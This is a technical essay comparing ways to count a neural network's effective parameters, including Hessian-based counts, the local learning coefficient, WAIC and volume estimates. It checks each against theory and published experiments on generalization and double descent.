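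The five-direction model, with n = 10,000 and α = 100, supports a more modest interpretation. For the flat direction, the BIC term adds 4.61, the second term subtracts 2.30, and −½ log α, one of the terms that do not grow with n, subtracts another 2.30, so the total is zero. For the direction with h_i = 0.1, the same three terms are 4.61, −1.10 and −2.30, which total 1.20. These totals equal MacKay's contraction penalty. The negative terms cancel a penalty that should not have been in BIC, and no direction at a minimum has a total below zero. An additional parameter can make the model simpler only if it also reduces the curvature in the other directions or allows smaller weights.

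Sun and Nielsen recognize that a Gaussian prior depends on the choice of coordinates and counts equivalent networks more than once. Jeffreys' prior, proportional to √det F, where F is the Fisher matrix, doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it is zero everywhere if F is always degenerate. They therefore assume that the parameter space is a product of a part with an invertible Fisher matrix and a part that has no effect on the predictions. Under this assumption, if the network can reproduce the true function, its minima are minimally singular and 2λ equals the rank of F.

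The Gaussian derivation excludes the remaining cases less visibly, by dropping the third- and higher-order terms of the loss on the grounds that the posterior width is of order n^(−1/2). In a quartic direction the width is of order n^(−1/4), so n times the quartic term doesn't shrink as n grows. The derivation therefore gives r/2 instead of λ as the coefficient of log n in the description length. The 2023 version suggests including higher-order terms and leaves experiments to future work.

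The next table gives the large-sample limits for three models. The second and third have a true function of zero and a solution with all weights at zero.

| Count | Five-direction model | y = w³x | Tanh network with 50 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2λ | 4 | ⅓ | 7.07 |
| Maddox and colleagues, with all eigenvalues | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearized Laplace, with the full matrix | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sun and Nielsen's local dimensionality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
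| Berezniuk and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| *Fisher Width* | 1.11 | Undefined | Undefined |

### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume around a trained network without assuming a quadratic loss. Like singular learning theory, their method concerns how much of parameter space behaves like the solution, and it uses a finite tolerance and a Gaussian distribution over the weights, as MacKay's count does. It gives the volume at one tolerance, whereas λ is the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

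The method defines similar behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one predicted distribution is from another. The region extends from the trained weights in every direction until the average divergence from the trained network's predictions reaches a cut-off, usually 0.01. The divergence is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so the method also works for a network that has not reached a minimum of the loss. The divergence's second-derivative matrix at the trained weights is the Fisher matrix.

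The ordinary volume of such a region can be infinite. In a data set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are never used, so their weights can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use the region's probability under the distribution of the network's initial weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they obtain a probability of one in 10 to the power 360 million.

This is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per parameter, while storing the weights in single precision takes 32 bits each. A code based on the initial distribution can be this long if training moves the weights far from typical initial values. Underestimating the volume would also make the computed code length larger, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

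The basic procedure, adapted from Huang and colleagues (2020), picks random directions and searches along each for the distance ρ at which the divergence reaches the cut-off. Ordinary volume in d dimensions is proportional to the average of ρ^d. This average is correct in principle, but a few extremely rare directions dominate it. For an ellipsoid, a typical squared distance is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean.

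Suppose a network has a million parameters, and the squared half-axes are 1 in half the directions and 100 in the others. The harmonic mean is 1.98 and the geometric mean is 10, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10 to the power 350,000. The spread of the samples gives no warning, because individual estimates differ by only about 300 powers of ten. (The article's formula for the variance of the logarithm contains an additional factor of d, which does not follow from the step before it.)

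Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often to reduce the error, and they correct for the uneven sampling. For an ellipsoid, stretching the sampling distribution by H^(−1/2) would give the exact volume from a single direction. They can compare such corrections easily because the estimator rarely overestimates by much, so a larger estimate is usually better.

On a network with 4,810 parameters, using the full Hessian of the divergence unexpectedly hardly improved on uniform sampling. Using only the Hessian's diagonal worked much better, as did using the running averages of squared gradients stored by Adam, a common training algorithm. One proposed explanation is that the flattest directions at the centre may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region. If so, local curvature poorly predicts the region's shape even at a tolerance of 0.01.

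The method usually uses 100 directions and needs only forward passes, which for Pythia were run on 20 text sequences. It therefore takes much less compute than the long sampling runs used to estimate the LLC. The estimated volume fell as Pythia trained, which fits the interpretation of volume in terms of information content.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cut-off. For Pythia, the log of the estimated volume rose with the log of the cut-off at a slope of about d/2, and an image network gave a similar result for cut-offs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². A bowl with positive curvature in all d directions has a slope of d/2, but estimated LLCs for networks are lower than that. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference to the use of KL divergence instead of the training loss, or to the Gaussian distribution, which limits the contribution of flat directions.

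The sampling method provides another explanation. In the valley with excess loss w₁² and a flat direction w₂, λ is ½. Along a ray at angle θ to the w₁ axis, the loss reaches ε at a distance of √ε/|cos θ|. The squared distance is proportional to ε on every ray except the exactly flat one, so a finite sample of rays gives a slope of 1, which is d/2. The same happens in d dimensions whenever the loss has some curvature along every sampled ray and the rays end well inside the Gaussian distribution. A measured slope of d/2 is therefore not evidence that a network has no flat directions.

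Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower method that could check the volumes. It runs the LLC sampler at a series of temperatures and combines the results by thermodynamic integration. Each estimated LLC is the slope of the local free energy against log β at one temperature, so integrating the estimates over log β gives the change in free energy, from which the volume can be calculated.

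## What each count says about test error

Statisticians use a parameter count to penalize a model's complexity in the evidence, where the count multiplies ½ log n. They also use it to predict the generalization gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data.

For a regular model that can reproduce the true distribution, the number of parameters d determines both the penalty in the evidence and the gap between test and training loss. Fitting lowers the average training loss to about d/(2n) below the loss of the best possible parameters. The same fitting errors raise the test loss to about d/(2n) above it, so the gap is about d/n. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds this gap to the training loss to estimate the test loss. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the penalty in the evidence is 460 for the whole data set, while the gap is 0.01 per example, or 100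 in total.

Other models need a different number for each purpose.

### Moody's result for squared error

MacKay's count predicts the gap exactly for a linear model with squared-error loss and weight decay. Suppose each observation y_i is an unknown true value plus independent noise of variance σ², and the test set has the same inputs as the training set but new noise.

1. The fitted values are a matrix A times the observations, so ŷ = Ay. Statisticians call A the influence matrix.
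2. For example i, the test error is (y′_i − ŷ_i)² and the training error is (y_i − ŷ_i)². The squared terms have the same averages in both, so the expected difference is 2E[y_i ŷ_i] − 2E[y′_i ŷ_i].
3. The new noise is independent of ŷ_i, but the old noise helped to determine it. The difference is therefore 2σ²A_ii.
4. Averaging over the examples gives an expected gap of 2σ² tr(A)/n.

Weight decay multiplies the fit along axis i by h_i/(h_i + z), so the trace of A is N_eff(z). Dividing by 2σ² to convert squared error into log-likelihood gives a gap of N_eff(z)/n. In the five-direction model, with 3.40 effective parameters and 10,000 examples, the gap is 0.00034. The derivation does not assume that the noise is Gaussian or that the model contains the true function.

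A small gap between training and test error does not imply a small test error. For example, very strong weight decay reduces N_eff to almost zero, but it also prevents the model from fitting the data.

Moody, in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, extended the result to nonlinear models by expanding to second order in the noise. His count adds up how much each fitted value moves when its own observation moves. In the notation used here, it is

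tr[G(H + zI)⁻¹],

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and H is the Hessian. This equals MacKay's count if G = H, which holds for a linear model or a perfect fit.

Moody's and MacKay's counts can differ even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the parameter is an angle w and the model predicts two values, cos w and sin w, so its prediction is always a point on a circle of radius 1. If the true point is 2 units from the centre, moving the observation sideways moves the nearest point on the circle half as far, and Moody's count is ½. If the true point is half a unit from the centre, Moody's count is 2. Without weight decay, MacKay's count is 1 in both cases.

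Moody tested his formula on a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped functions), fitted to 50 noisy observations of another such sum. He trained on 10 data sets at each strength of weight decay and calculated the count implied by the average gap. His full count matched this implied count to within experimental error. The linearized count, MacKay's sum, matched it only when the weight decay was very strong. This is one small problem, but it shows that the difference between G and H can matter in practice.

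The assumption of fixed inputs also matters when d is close to n. For ordinary least squares with 50 independent Gaussian inputs and 100 examples, the expected test error is 1.5σ² at the training inputs but 2.02σ² at new ones. The training error is 0.5σ², so the gap at new inputs is 1.52σ², while Moody's formula predicts σ².

### The trace criterion for misspecified models

The gap also changes if the model cannot reproduce the true distribution. Takeuchi derived a correction for this case in 1976, and Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari later developed a version for neural networks. The correction uses a matrix C, whose entries are products of pairs of loss derivatives on one example, averaged over the true distribution. The empirical Fisher matrix estimates C from the training data.

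1. At the best parameters w₀, the population loss has zero slope, but the training loss has a random slope with covariance C/n.
2. This slope shifts the training minimum away from w₀ by a random amount with covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n.
3. The shift raises the test loss by tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n) on average and lowers the training loss by the same amount.

The expected gap is therefore tr(H⁻¹C)/n. If the model can reproduce the true distribution, C equals H and the trace is d. With weight decay, (H + zI)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹, and the trace becomes N_eff(z) if C = H.

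Suppose the model y = wx assumes noise of variance 1 but the real variance is 4. Then H is 1 and C is 4, so the single parameter contributes 4/n to the gap. MacKay's method would remove this error by estimating σ² from the data, but a single σ² cannot describe noise whose variance changes with the input, so the error from that would remain.

The trace is hard to apply to deep networks because their Hessians have so many eigenvalues near zero, and taking the inverse magnifies any error in them. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) inverts H only on the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a constant times the largest. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, add a small multiple of the identity instead, which acts like MacKay's z. Both methods therefore require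 a choice of cut-off. (The formulas in the second article omit the factor 1/n.)

Naganuma and colleagues justify the criterion for networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that it behaves almost like its linearization throughout training. They argue that training then has a unique solution with approximately Gaussian errors, and they report that the criterion stops tracking the gap outside this regime. They use a large ratio of weights (d) to examples (n) as a sign of the regime. But a linearized network with one output and more weights than examples has at least d − n flat directions on the training data, so its training Hessian has no inverse. The Gaussian result also holds for large n at fixed d, so the argument does not establish what happens when d is much larger than n.

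They also replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, claiming that the two are equal for softmax classifiers with piecewise linear units. The earlier classifier with log-odds ab is a counterexample. It has no nonlinear units, yet at a = b = 0 its Fisher matrix is zero and its Hessian is not. The two matrices can differ because the Hessian includes second derivatives of the log-odds with respect to weights in different layers, and the Fisher matrix does not.

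### Watanabe's two constants

Singular learning theory gives the gap for models whose Hessian has no inverse, but for a different kind of prediction. Instead of using one set of weights, a Bayesian averages the predicted probabilities over the posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the expected losses of this average for large n:

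expected test loss ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n

expected training loss ≈ L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n.

The test loss exceeds the optimum by λ/n, and the gap between test and training loss is 2ν/n. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log-probabilities of the training examples vary across the posterior.

The first formula also gives the growth in free energy per added example, which Chen and colleagues use to derive their learning capacity. So λ determines both a model's complexity penalty in the free energy and its excess test loss, but not the gap between test and training loss. In a regular model that can reproduce the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2, which gives the classical gap of d/n.

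λ and ν can differ in a misspecified model even if it is regular. λ is still d/2, but 2ν is tr(H⁻¹C). (Watanabe's article gives this trace as ν, but its other formulas require the factor of 2.) For the line with assumed noise variance 1 and real noise variance 4, 2λ is 1 and 2ν is 4. The expected test loss is 2/n above the optimum for the single best fit and 0.5/n above it for the Bayesian average. Averaging over slopes widens the predicted distribution slightly, which helps because the assumed noise was too small.

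The constants can also differ when the model is correct but singular. In the earlier model y = w³x, with noise of variance 1 and a true slope of zero, 2λ is ⅓. To calculate ν, let t be √n times the slope w³, and let ξ be √n times the error of the least-squares slope. For large n, ξ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the posterior density of t is proportional to |t|^(−2/3) exp(−t²/2 + ξt). The posterior variance of t, averaged over ξ, equals 2ν, which is 0.557 by numerical integration.

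The next table gives the expected losses in this model, multiplied by n.

| Prediction | Test loss above optimum | Training loss below optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| One random draw from the posterior | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Single best fit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The best fit has the same training and test losses as an ordinary line, because cubing w only relabels the slopes. The gap between those losses is three times 2λ/n. The singularity reduces the gap only for predictions that use the posterior, which gives extra weight to slopes near zero.

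Here MacKay's count depends on where one evaluates the Hessian. The count is 0 at the true solution, w = 0. With 10,000 examples, a typical fitted slope is 0.01, which the model reaches near w = 0.21. The curvature there is about 0.02, and with a prior precision of 1 the count is 0.99. The count at the fitted slope therefore predicts the gap of the best fit well, but it does not measure the degeneracy at the true solution.

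Watanabe warns that maximum likelihood can do much worse than Bayesian averaging in singular models. The maximum likelihood estimate may diverge, and when it exists, its test loss depends on how well the most favourable of many parameters with equal expected loss fits the noise.

### Estimating ν from the training data

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the Bayesian test loss without a test set. It requires draws from the ordinary posterior, at β = 1.

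1. For each training example, average its predicted probability over the draws and take the negative logarithm. The mean over the examples is the Bayesian training loss.
2. For each example, compute the variance of its log-probability across the draws. The sum over the examples is the functional variance V.
3. Add V/n to the training loss.

For large n, the expected value of V is 2ν, so V/2 estimates ν. Watanabe proves that the expected value of WAIC matches the expected test loss up to terms smaller than 1/n, for both regular and singular models that meet his conditions. WAIC also differs from leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others, by an amount of order 1/n².

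On a quadratic loss, V connects all the counts in this section. The posterior covariance is (nH + αI)⁻¹, and a small change in the weights changes each log-probability in proportion to its derivatives. Adding up the resulting variances gives

V ≈ tr[C(H + zI)⁻¹].

This is the trace criterion with weight decay, and it equals N_eff(z) if C = H. To assess MacKay's count as a predictor of the gap, we should therefore compare it with 2ν. Comparing it with 2λ tests whether it measures the model's complexity correctly. The inequality N_eff(z) ≤ 2λ at a population minimum does not determine whether MacKay's count underestimates or overestimates the gap.

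As the data grow, V settles to a fixed value in a regular model but can remain random in a singular one. For y = w³x, V is 0.33 if the least-squares slope is exactly zero and 1.24 if it is two standard errors from zero, however large n is. One data set therefore does not determine ν, even with perfect sampling.

A related limitation of cross-validation is that a data set with an unusually low cross-validation error has an unusually high test error. Here the cross-validation error is the cross-validation loss minus the best parameters' loss on the same data, and the test error is the test loss minus those parameters' loss on new data. Watanabe proves that the two errors add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms, and 2λ/n does not depend on which data set was drawn.

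The deviance information criterion (DIC), an older Bayesian criterion, fails more seriously. Its parameter count is based on the average training loss of the posterior draws minus the loss at their average weights. In the model y = abx with a true slope of 6, the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) fit equally well. If the prior treats both signs alike, the average weights are a = b = 0, which give a slope of zero. The loss there is so high that the parameter count is large and negative.

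### A bound near a perfect solution

Watanabe's formulas concern posterior averages, but Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound that also applies to a single set of trained weights. It uses the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in a set to within a distance τ. Here the set contains the loss functions of all networks whose weights lie within a distance δ of a perfect solution w₀. For suitable constants L and C, and for τ greater than Cδ², the covering number is at most

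(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ).

A standard argument turns this into a bound on test loss. If B is the largest possible loss in the neighbourhood, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), all weights in the neighbourhood satisfy

test loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η.

The proof of the covering bound first obtains the Hessian rank r as the exponent.

1. Divide the directions around w₀ into r curved ones and d − r with zero curvature.
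2. Show that in the second group, the loss on every individual example has zero slope at w₀. A step of length δ in these directions therefore changes the loss by at most a constant times δ².
3. Put this change into the term Cδ². Only a ball in the r curved directions still needs covering, which gives the exponent r.
4. Replace r with 2λ, using the inequality r ≤ 2λ.

The last step can only loosen the bound. The theorem links λ to the test loss of trained networks, but the same proof gives a tighter bound in terms of r. The two bounds can also rank solutions differently. Among the GELU solutions described earlier, one has r = 7 and 2λ = 7, and another has r = 4 and 2λ = 8.5. If the constants were the same for both, the λ bound would be lower for the first solution and the r bound would be lower for the second.

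This is not strong evidence that the Hessian rank explains generalization better, because the proof puts everything the Hessian does not capture into the Cδ² term. For the linear network with 200 weights, all at zero, the rank r is 0 and the square-root term in the rank version disappears, even though the network can represent many functions with nearby weights.

The bound applies only if the model can reproduce the true function, the inputs and outputs are bounded, and the loss is analytic, which excludes rectified linear units. At every perfect solution, the covariance of the loss derivatives must also be at most a constant times the Hessian, which holds for the negative log-likelihood. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the trained weights lie within δ of w₀.

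The constants depend on w₀, so a smaller λ does not guarantee a smaller bound. If δ is fixed, the term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows. It is as small as the square-root term only if the trained weights lie within a distance of order n^(−1/4) of w₀.

The numbers are also too large to be useful at moderate sample sizes. With L = B = 1, 2λ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the square-root term is 3.04, although no loss can exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only after about 92,000 examples. Watanabe's formula gives an excess test loss of 0.0005 for the same λ and sample size of 10,000.

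Muta and Imaizumi apply the bound to the three solutions of their 26-weight linear network. One solution has a larger λ than the other two, so the bounds differ, but all three compute the true function exactly and have the same test loss. The bounds describe how much the gap can vary among the networks around each solution.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

None of these theorems gives the gap between training and test error for an ordinary trained network. Moody's formula and the trace criterion describe a single fitted solution but rely on expansions around a well-defined minimum. Watanabe's formulas allow degenerate minima but describe a posterior rather than a single solution. Muta and Imaizumi's bound allows degenerate minima and applies to a single solution, but it holds only near a perfect solution and has unknown constants.

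If noisy training resembled drawing one set of weights from a posterior with inverse temperature β, the gap would be 2ν(β)/n. Watanabe shows that ν, unlike λ, can depend on β. As β goes to infinity, the posterior concentrates on the best fit, and in the model y = w³x the gap for the best fit is almost twice the gap at β = 1. Predicting the gap from ν would therefore require knowing which temperature, if any, describes the training procedure.

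The estimated LLC cannot be used to compute ν, because its sampler runs at β = 1/log n and records only the average loss, while WAIC requires the variance of each example's log-probability at β = 1. Naganuma and colleagues consider WAIC better suited than the trace criterion to networks outside the neural tangent kernel regime, but too computationally demanding for large ones. They cite a less demanding method by Okuno and Yano (2023), which estimates the functional variance with Langevin sampling and uses only first derivatives. According to their summary, Okuno and Yano show that the functional variance describes the generalization gap even in some models with more parameters than examples, where Watanabe's large-sample theory does not apply.

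## Measurements on trained networks

The theorems about test error do not cover ordinary trained networks, so the evidence for using either count on these networks comes from experiments. Researchers have checked whether a count matches a value known from theory, whether it ranks trained solutions by test error, and whether it changes when the function a network computes becomes more complicated. Success at one does not imply success at another. For example, the perfect solutions of the earlier 26-weight linear network have different values of λ but the same test loss.

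### Complexity relative to a model

Skalse (2023) raised a more basic objection in *My criticism of singular learning theory*. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, Skalse called it tautological to explain trained networks' tendency to compute simple functions by a preference for solutions with low λ. A low λ means that a function takes up a large volume of the model's parameter space, so a preference for low λ is a preference for whatever functions the model favours. This does not explain why those functions are also simple by an outside standard, such as the length of the shortest program that computes them.

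Lau and colleagues accept the point. In their earlier example, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), the random lookup table f₂ needs a much longer program than the identity function f₁ but has the lower λ.

The Hessian rank puts the two functions in the same order. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the squared difference between f₁ and f₂ averages 1. If the identity is the true function, the excess loss is ½(1 − w⁸)², which has curvature 64 at w = 1. If the table is the true function, the excess loss is ½w¹⁶, which has zero curvature at w = 0. The rank is therefore 1 for the identity and 0 for the table. With a cut-off of z = 0.01, MacKay's count is 0.9998 for the identity and 0 for the table. Skalse's objection therefore applies to Hessian-based counts as well as to the local learning coefficient.

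Lau and colleagues call their example contrived. They suspect that a network's weights work more like source code than like a dial between two predefined functions. If so, λ might agree with an outside standard after all. They offer this as an intuition for future work.

### Linear networks with known coefficients

In 2024, Aoyagi published a formula that gives exact values of λ for linear networks of any depth. Lau and colleagues used it to test their estimator on 545 random networks in six size groups, from about a thousand to 100 million weights.

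1. They chose the number of layers and the layer widths at random. In the largest group, the networks had up to 40 hidden layers with 500 to 3,000 units each.
2. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, then reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half.
3. They drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10, and used the network's own outputs, without noise, as the correct answers.
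4. They ran the sampler from these weights with g = 1 and compared the estimated LLC with Aoyagi's formula.

The estimates followed the exact values across the whole range of sizes. They also did so when Lau and colleagues first trained each network for 50,000 steps and started the sampler from the trained weights. Some sampling runs diverged and produced no estimate.

This is the best evidence that the estimator can measure λ, but linear networks are a favourable case. The inputs have a variance of 33 and the weights are typically about 1 in size, so most of the non-zero curvatures should be large. The lengths of the sampling runs correspond to curvature cut-offs between about 0.003 and 0.02, so the sampler had time to spread out along most of the curved directions. Networks trained on photographs have many more directions with small curvature. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient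 at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports the same kind of test and warns that it does not establish accuracy for nonlinear networks. The paper adds that nobody had yet calculated an exact coefficient for a deep nonlinear network.

The comparison also mixes two quantities, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, while the sampler estimated λ starting from one chosen at random. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small, but in the 26-weight network, a random solution whose output matrix lacks full rank has a 2λ of 21, while the smallest value is 14. Such a difference is easy to overlook on their main plot because its logarithmic axes cover several orders of magnitude.

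Lau and colleagues did not compute the Hessian rank r for these networks, so their result supports the estimator without showing that a Hessian count would have failed. If every weight matrix has full rank, 2λ equals r. Only about one in a thousand of the networks with ten matrices has full rank in all of them, so the experiment included many solutions where 2λ and r can differ.

Furman and Lau also tracked the LLC estimate during training. If a linear network starts with very small weights, gradient descent pauses near a series of saddle points, and the matrix the network computes has a higher rank at each successive one. The estimated LLC rose each time the training loss dropped to a new level, matching these increases in rank, although λ is strictly undefined at a saddle.

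A Hessian count would also show this change. In a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the outer-product part of the Hessian has rank 19, 36 or 51 when the network computes a matrix of rank 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Furman and Lau acknowledge that the training loss alone reveals the jumps in a linear network. They expect the LLC to be more useful where the loss does not reveal such jumps.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimated LLC while training small transformers, the type of network behind language models. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, they matched changes in the LLC curve to the appearance of new linguistic abilities. Exact coefficients are not available for these models, so the evidence consists of this match in timing.

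### Double descent and the Hessian count

As a network becomes wider, its test loss often falls, rises near the width at which it can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. The raw parameter count rises throughout, so a higher count does not consistently correspond to higher or lower test loss.

Maddox and colleagues reproduced double descent by training ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They computed N_eff from the 100 largest eigenvalues of the training loss's Hessian. Among networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, N_eff and the test loss both fell as width increased.

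Another experiment varied both the width and the depth of a convolutional network. Wide, shallow networks reached a low training loss but had a high N_eff and a high test loss. Deeper networks had a lower N_eff and a lower test loss. Networks with the same number of weights could differ considerably in test loss, and N_eff followed these differences.

Maddox and colleagues compared N_eff with four other measures.

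- Path-norm squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, and takes the square root of the summed outputs. It does not use the training data.
- Log path-norm is the logarithm of that number.
- PAC-Bayes flatness is 1/σ², where σ is the largest amount of random noise in the weights that raises the training error by at most 0.1 on average.
- The magnitude-aware version scales the noise to the size of each weight.

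The table gives the correlation of each measure with test loss among networks whose training loss was below 0.1. The last column covers networks trained with 20 percent of the labels wrong.

| Measure | ResNet18, varying width | Convolutional network, varying width and depth | ResNet18 with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| N_eff | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.66 |
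| Magnitude-aware flatness | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Log path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

N_eff was far more consistent than the two flatness measures, one of which changed sign. But log path-norm did at least as well. Maddox and colleagues also report correlations with test error and with the gap between test and training performance, and log path-norm had a higher correlation than N_eff in six of the nine total comparisons. They introduced the logarithm after plain path-norm performed poorly. They still prefer N_eff because log path-norm depends only on the weights, is sensitive to the range of model sizes, and does not explain why a network should generalize.

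These are reasonable reasons to prefer an interpretable measure. However, if a function of the weights alone predicts test loss as well as N_eff does, a high correlation between N_eff and test loss is weak evidence that test loss depends on the number of determined directions.

Width alone could produce much of the correlation. Once a ResNet18 is wide enough to fit the training data, making it wider lowers the test loss, so any quantity that falls steadily with width will correlate with test loss. The tables do not include width for comparison. The experiment that varied both width and depth is less open to this objection, because a single trend in width could not explain its results.

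The training loss is another possible shared cause. With cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the training labels. The total probability it assigns to wrong labels is about 0.1 at a training loss of 0.1 and 0.001 at a loss of 0.001, so the eigenvalues could differ by a factor of about 100 between two networks that both pass the filter. If the 100 largest eigenvalues are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and z is 0.01, N_eff is 69. If a lower loss divides every eigenvalue by 100, N_eff falls to 4.2, although the same directions still determine the predictions. Wider networks usually reach a lower training loss in the same number of epochs, which would lower their N_eff.

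### A puzzle in the linear example

Maddox and colleagues report the same agreement in linear regression. They used 200 data points, 20 informative features, and a growing number of pure noise features. The test error peaked and then fell as they added features, and they report that N_eff tracked it.

At a fixed cut-off z, adding features to a linear model with squared error cannot lower N_eff, because it never lowers any of the Hessian's eigenvalues when they are ranked by size. With independent Gaussian features and z = 0.01, N_eff is about 98 for 100 features, 181 for 200 and 198 for 400. For N_eff to fall, either z has to increase or the features have to shrink as their number grows, and Maddox and colleagues describe neither change.

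The difference r − N_eff does rise and fall with the test error, from about 2 for 100 features to 19 for 200 and back to 2 for 400. It counts directions that have some curvature, but too little for the data to determine them well. Without a penalty, noise can shift the fit a long way along these directions, so least squares predicts badly when the number of features is close to the number of data points. In this example, weakly determined directions cause the peak in test error, rather than a large number of well-determined ones.

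The linear result may not hold for ResNets, because training changes the curvature of a nonlinear network. Maddox and colleagues tested whether N_eff tracks test loss in small networks, where they could compute every eigenvalue. They trained on 3,000 points arranged in two spirals, with 25 repetitions. As depth increased, N_eff and the test loss both rose and then fell. As width increased, both stayed roughly constant once the network fitted the data. The agreement therefore holds in these networks even when the small eigenvalues are included.

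### Moving the weights in flat directions

Maddox and colleagues also tested directly whether N_eff leaves out directions that matter. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from two classes in the plane and computed all the Hessian's eigenvectors. They then moved the weights away from the solution and looked at the predictions.

A step of length 10 along a random combination of the 500 flattest directions left every label unchanged, even though it was half as long as the whole weight vector. A step of length 0.1 along the three steepest directions visibly moved the boundary between the classes. The result was similar for a network of about 62,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10. As its weights were moved further in directions other than the steepest 200, the network still gave more than 99 percent of the training and test images the same label as before.

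These results support the Hessian count more directly than the correlations do. They suggest that many of the directions the count ignores are nearly flat over a long distance, and a flat direction adds nothing to λ either. However, checking for changed labels is a coarse test, because a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance could add up to ¼ to λ without a step of this size changing any labels.

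### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to test whether the estimated LLC depends on how a network is trained. They varied one setting of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a time, estimated the LLC at regular intervals, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Setting | Values | Other settings | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
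| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have been used to tell them apart. Repeating the learning rate and batch size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave similar results.

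The pattern is consistent, but the estimates may not be close to λ because the sampling runs were short. In the learning-rate and momentum experiments, the run length gives the curvature cut-off of about 0.36 mentioned earlier. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature well below this cut-off adds about 1.3 times its curvature to the estimate, but ½ to λ. A million directions with curvature 0.001 would add about 1,300 to the estimate and 500,000 to λ. Halving their curvature would halve the first number and leave the second unchanged.

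In this range the estimated LLC behaves like a partial trace of the Hessian, so it could fall because directions have become flatter, even if their number stays the same. Higher learning rates can flatten them. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is unstable in any direction with a curvature above 2 divided by the learning rate. This limit is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 at 0.2. Training also gets further in 30,000 steps at a higher learning rate, so the network may end with more certain predictions and smaller curvatures. The curvatures can differ by a factor of ten between training losses of 0.001 and 0.0001, although both losses look like zero on a plot.

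Lau and colleagues also added a penalty on the squared weights, with strengths up to 0.1, and found lower estimates with stronger penalties. These estimates have an additional bias because the researchers left the penalty out of the loss they sampled. The trained weights are therefore not a minimum of that loss, and the sampler drifts toward lower loss.

Suppose, for example, that a single quadratic direction has curvature 1, a best-fit weight of 1 and a penalty of 0.01w². Training ends at w = 0.98. After a long run on the 50,000 images, this direction contributes −0.39 to the estimate instead of 0.5. A stronger penalty moves the trained weight further from the best fit and lowers the estimate more, although the direction's exact λ is still ½.

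Sampler tuning is less likely to explain the pattern. Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings in one calibration run per experiment and kept them fixed, so they could not have adjusted the settings to favour a particular learning rate. But fixed settings do not suit all networks equally well. Some runs diverged or gave negative estimates, and the researchers removed these by hand. They say such runs were too rare to change the curves and only widened the error bars.

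### Natural gradient descent

Two studies measured both the trace of the Hessian and the estimated LLC on the same trained networks. The trace is a poor substitute for MacKay's count. In the five-direction model, raising the largest eigenvalue from 10 to 100 raises the trace from 11.11 to 101.11, but changes N_eff at z = 0.01 by less than 0.001 and leaves 2λ at 4. Of the experiments described here, only Muta and Imaizumi's checks on small networks compare estimated LLCs with the eigenvalues that MacKay's count requires.

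In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This makes the steps longer in flat directions and shorter in steep ones. To keep the inverse finite, they added a multiple of the identity to the matrix before inverting it. They expected the method to move networks away from highly degenerate solutions and so give a higher λ.

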